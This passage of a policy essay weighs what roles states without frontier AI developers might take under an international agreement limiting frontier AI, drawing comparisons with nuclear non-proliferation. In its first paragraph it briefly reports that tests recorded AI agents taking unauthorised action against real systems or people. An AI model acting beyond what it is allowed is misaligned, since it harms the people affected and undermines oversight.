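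The AI institutes do more practical work. Belfield's list of the network's founders includes Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and Japan, but not China. Schwab and colleagues report that during tests in 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. Developers and other governments take this skilled work seriously. But almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, and none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union requires developers to submit to evaluation. These institutes mostly depend on companies' consent, whereas a treaty authorises IAEA inspectors' visits.

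Countries have taken turns hosting the AI summits. The UK government described handing the role on to South Korea and then France after the first summit in 2023, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, invited the other G20 countries to a summit in India in February 2026 (The Press). A host gets a few days of attention and some say over the agenda. Rotation gives many governments a turn, but none keeps the role long enough to acquire Geneva's reputation as a host.

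Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has pitched the country as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan. When Britain presides over the G20 in 2027, it will seek a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI is kept away from bad actors. The AI Security Institute will draft international standards, and Britain is offering the institute's expertise to other countries.

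The announcement includes no seats, membership rules or powers. For now, the compact is a role Britain has created for itself, and it may raise Britain's standing more than anyone else's. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, so other governments may ask why they should accept standards Britain has not yet imposed on itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China on board. Brazil found that a broker can't supply that kind of consent when it tried to settle the dispute over Iran's uranium.

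### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A state that forgoes frontier AI loses much more than one that forgoes nuclear weapons, because frontier AI can bring income, military advantage and scientific results at once. An unused nuclear weapon produces no income or cures for disease. When Sweden gave up its plans for nuclear weapons, it saved their cost and kept its civil nuclear industry. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose would give up beneficial capabilities and cost industry money. Countries could keep using existing AI, which reduces the loss, but they would miss what better systems might have done.

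A role in policing limits on frontier AI might not last as long as an office tied to the NPT, which South Africa helped make permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* observes that most proposals plan for the limits to end, because a permanent limit would forgo too many of AI's benefits. A seat on the body that polices the limits could end with them, although Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

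Exclusion from frontier AI is also partial, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with enough chips can then run those models. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index where the leading closed model scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Mozilla, using a different measure, puts the gap at about 4.4 months. By contrast, no nuclear power publishes even its older weapon designs.

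A government that can run a nearly current model has less to be compensated for. But it depends on foreign developers continuing to publish their models. According to Mozilla, American officials debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Raschka notes that developers may also have better models that they have not released. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a three-month lead could matter much more.

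Abstaining from frontier AI currently earns a state no particular respect. Governments seem to regard AI much as they regarded nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, as a mark of scientific progress. Burnham wants nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A state could follow that principle while building frontier AI, so abstaining would earn no special credit even if every government accepted the principle. If the finding by Miller and colleagues about uncontested norms applies here, governments would have to agree that abstaining is admirable before a state could gain much status from it.

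Most excluded states also have no programme to trade. South Africa had bombs to destroy and Argentina had an enrichment plant to open, but a country without a frontier developer would be promising not to do something it can't do. The exceptions are mostly states in the chip supply chain. Belfield points out that many steps in that chain have only one to three companies worldwide, so the few states that host them have leverage.

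Taiwan has the most leverage because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could not easily join the agreement because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does with the NPT. Taiwan would then contribute more than almost any other government without having a formal place. Their willingness to admit states with leverage to the council also creates the familiar risk that governments will acquire leverage to get a seat.

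Lastly, companies hold much of the capability. Before announcing his plan, Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their research. States without a frontier developer have even less leverage because, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they cannot license or tax the companies they deal with. Belfield sees an advantage in this concentration, since regulators could focus on five to ten very large companies. But an inspector from an excluded state could enter those companies' data centres only if the American or Chinese government required the companies to admit the inspector.

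### One offer to three kinds of state

An agreement could reserve some elected council seats for excluded states, set up inspection centres with local staff in several regions, and rotate the council's chair among its members. The centres would have real work, since inspections would be much easier from a base in the region. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within twelve hours from an international airport.

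Three kinds of state would probably respond differently. A Sweden-like state is rich, technically skilled and protected by allies. A Brazil-like state is large, has long resented its status, and wants to shield an industry from outsiders. An India-like state expects to be a great power and hopes to reach the frontier itself.

| Question | Sweden-like | Brazil-like | India-like |
|---|---|---|---|
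| When would the role be available? | On signing, though it could start building a testing role now | On signing, if the text guarantees it | On signing, but waiting might bring better terms |
| Who could grant or withdraw it? | The other members, though its expertise would remain its own | Voters in its region, including rivals | The United States and China, if it wants equality with them |
| Would the decision-makers value it? | Yes, especially diplomats and scientists | Diplomats would; industry and the armed forces less so | Only as a permanent seat |
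| What material benefit would come with it? | Skilled jobs and early knowledge of risks | Jobs, and chips if the deal includes them | Little beside what it would forgo |
| How long would it last? | As long as its experts stayed useful | One term on the council, longer for the centre | Until it could build frontier AI |

The Sweden-like state would probably accept gladly, and the inspection centre would suit it best. Checking how data centres use their chips is a technical problem that matters to both leading powers, as was the test-ban work of Sweden's seismologists. But this state would probably have signed anyway. It has little to give up, and its government would value an ally's protection more than a chair.

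An elected seat would do less for the Brazil-like state, since Brazil's terms on the UN Security Council have not stopped it wanting a permanent place. The inspection centre might achieve more if the terms were equal, as they are in ABACC, so that Brazil and the United States inspected each other's data centres. The US government would dislike this, but the draft by Scher and colleagues already requires it to admit Chinese inspectors. Admitting Brazilians as well would be a smaller step, though each additional nationality increases the risk that someone leaks commercial or military secrets.

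Equal inspection might not win over the companies and officers who would lose something. A state like Brazil might want the centre to hire its AI engineers and give them enough computing power to maintain their skills, much as reactor exports kept INVAP's engineers employed.

A state like India is the hardest to satisfy. At the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, Modi called for a global compact on AI and for technology platforms built on open source rather than "exclusive models", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. He was asking for both rules and access, so a seat in AI governance without access to the technology would meet only part of his request. India also has good reason to think that waiting can work, because in 2008 it obtained nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.

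A permanent seat with the same veto as the United States and China might persuade such a state to join. But the council would find it harder to agree, and a state like Brazil would immediately ask for the same. Adding more members would dilute the seats, as happened on the IAEA's board. Since this state is one of the few that might otherwise reach the frontier, the negotiators could reasonably accept these drawbacks, but they would be rewarding the capacity to build frontier AI more than the decision not to build it.

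### Whether such roles are worth offering

Schwab and colleagues think excluded states acting alone can't write treaties that constrain the frontier laboratories, but are well placed to build "the operational machinery" around such treaties. A limit on frontier AI would need a lot of this machinery. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover every country, so someone would have to check data centres in places where American and Chinese inspectors may not be welcome.

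Outside inspectors could also make an AI agreement more trustworthy. If the United States and China ran the agreement by themselves, each might overlook the other's lapses. ABACC raises the same doubt, but far more would be at stake with AI. An excluded state with its own inspectors could check for itself that the two powers had stopped. It would want that information even if the inspecting role brought it no prestige.

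The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, gives the best reason for doubt. He argues that states without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but capture few of its gains. In his view, their attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic regulation never achieved much and are now counterproductive. He also argues that their instinct to seek sovereignty over AI leaves them on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should concentrate on how AI is used within their own borders. On this view, offices and committees would distract an excluded state from its real problem, which is economic.

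The promises might also be broken once a state has built superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree to share power while neither knew who would reach superintelligence first, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent to a 20 per cent chance of everything. After one of them had won, it would have no incentive to share. An excluded state has even less leverage because it has no chance of winning to give up in exchange. It also could not easily threaten to withdraw. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it could face military action if it then worked towards superintelligence.

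American policy is a more immediate obstacle. Deccan Herald reported that in 2025 the Trump administration rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over AI. The UN vote the following February was consistent with that. A seat on a council that the United States refuses to join would give a state little power and probably little status.

Leicht's objection is weaker if the leading powers stop as well, because excluded states would then not be missing out on growing gains. They could do useful work inspecting the halt, and a council seat would give them a say in when it ended. If a few countries carried on, though, an excluded state would do better to ask first for chips, access to the best models and a share of the income.
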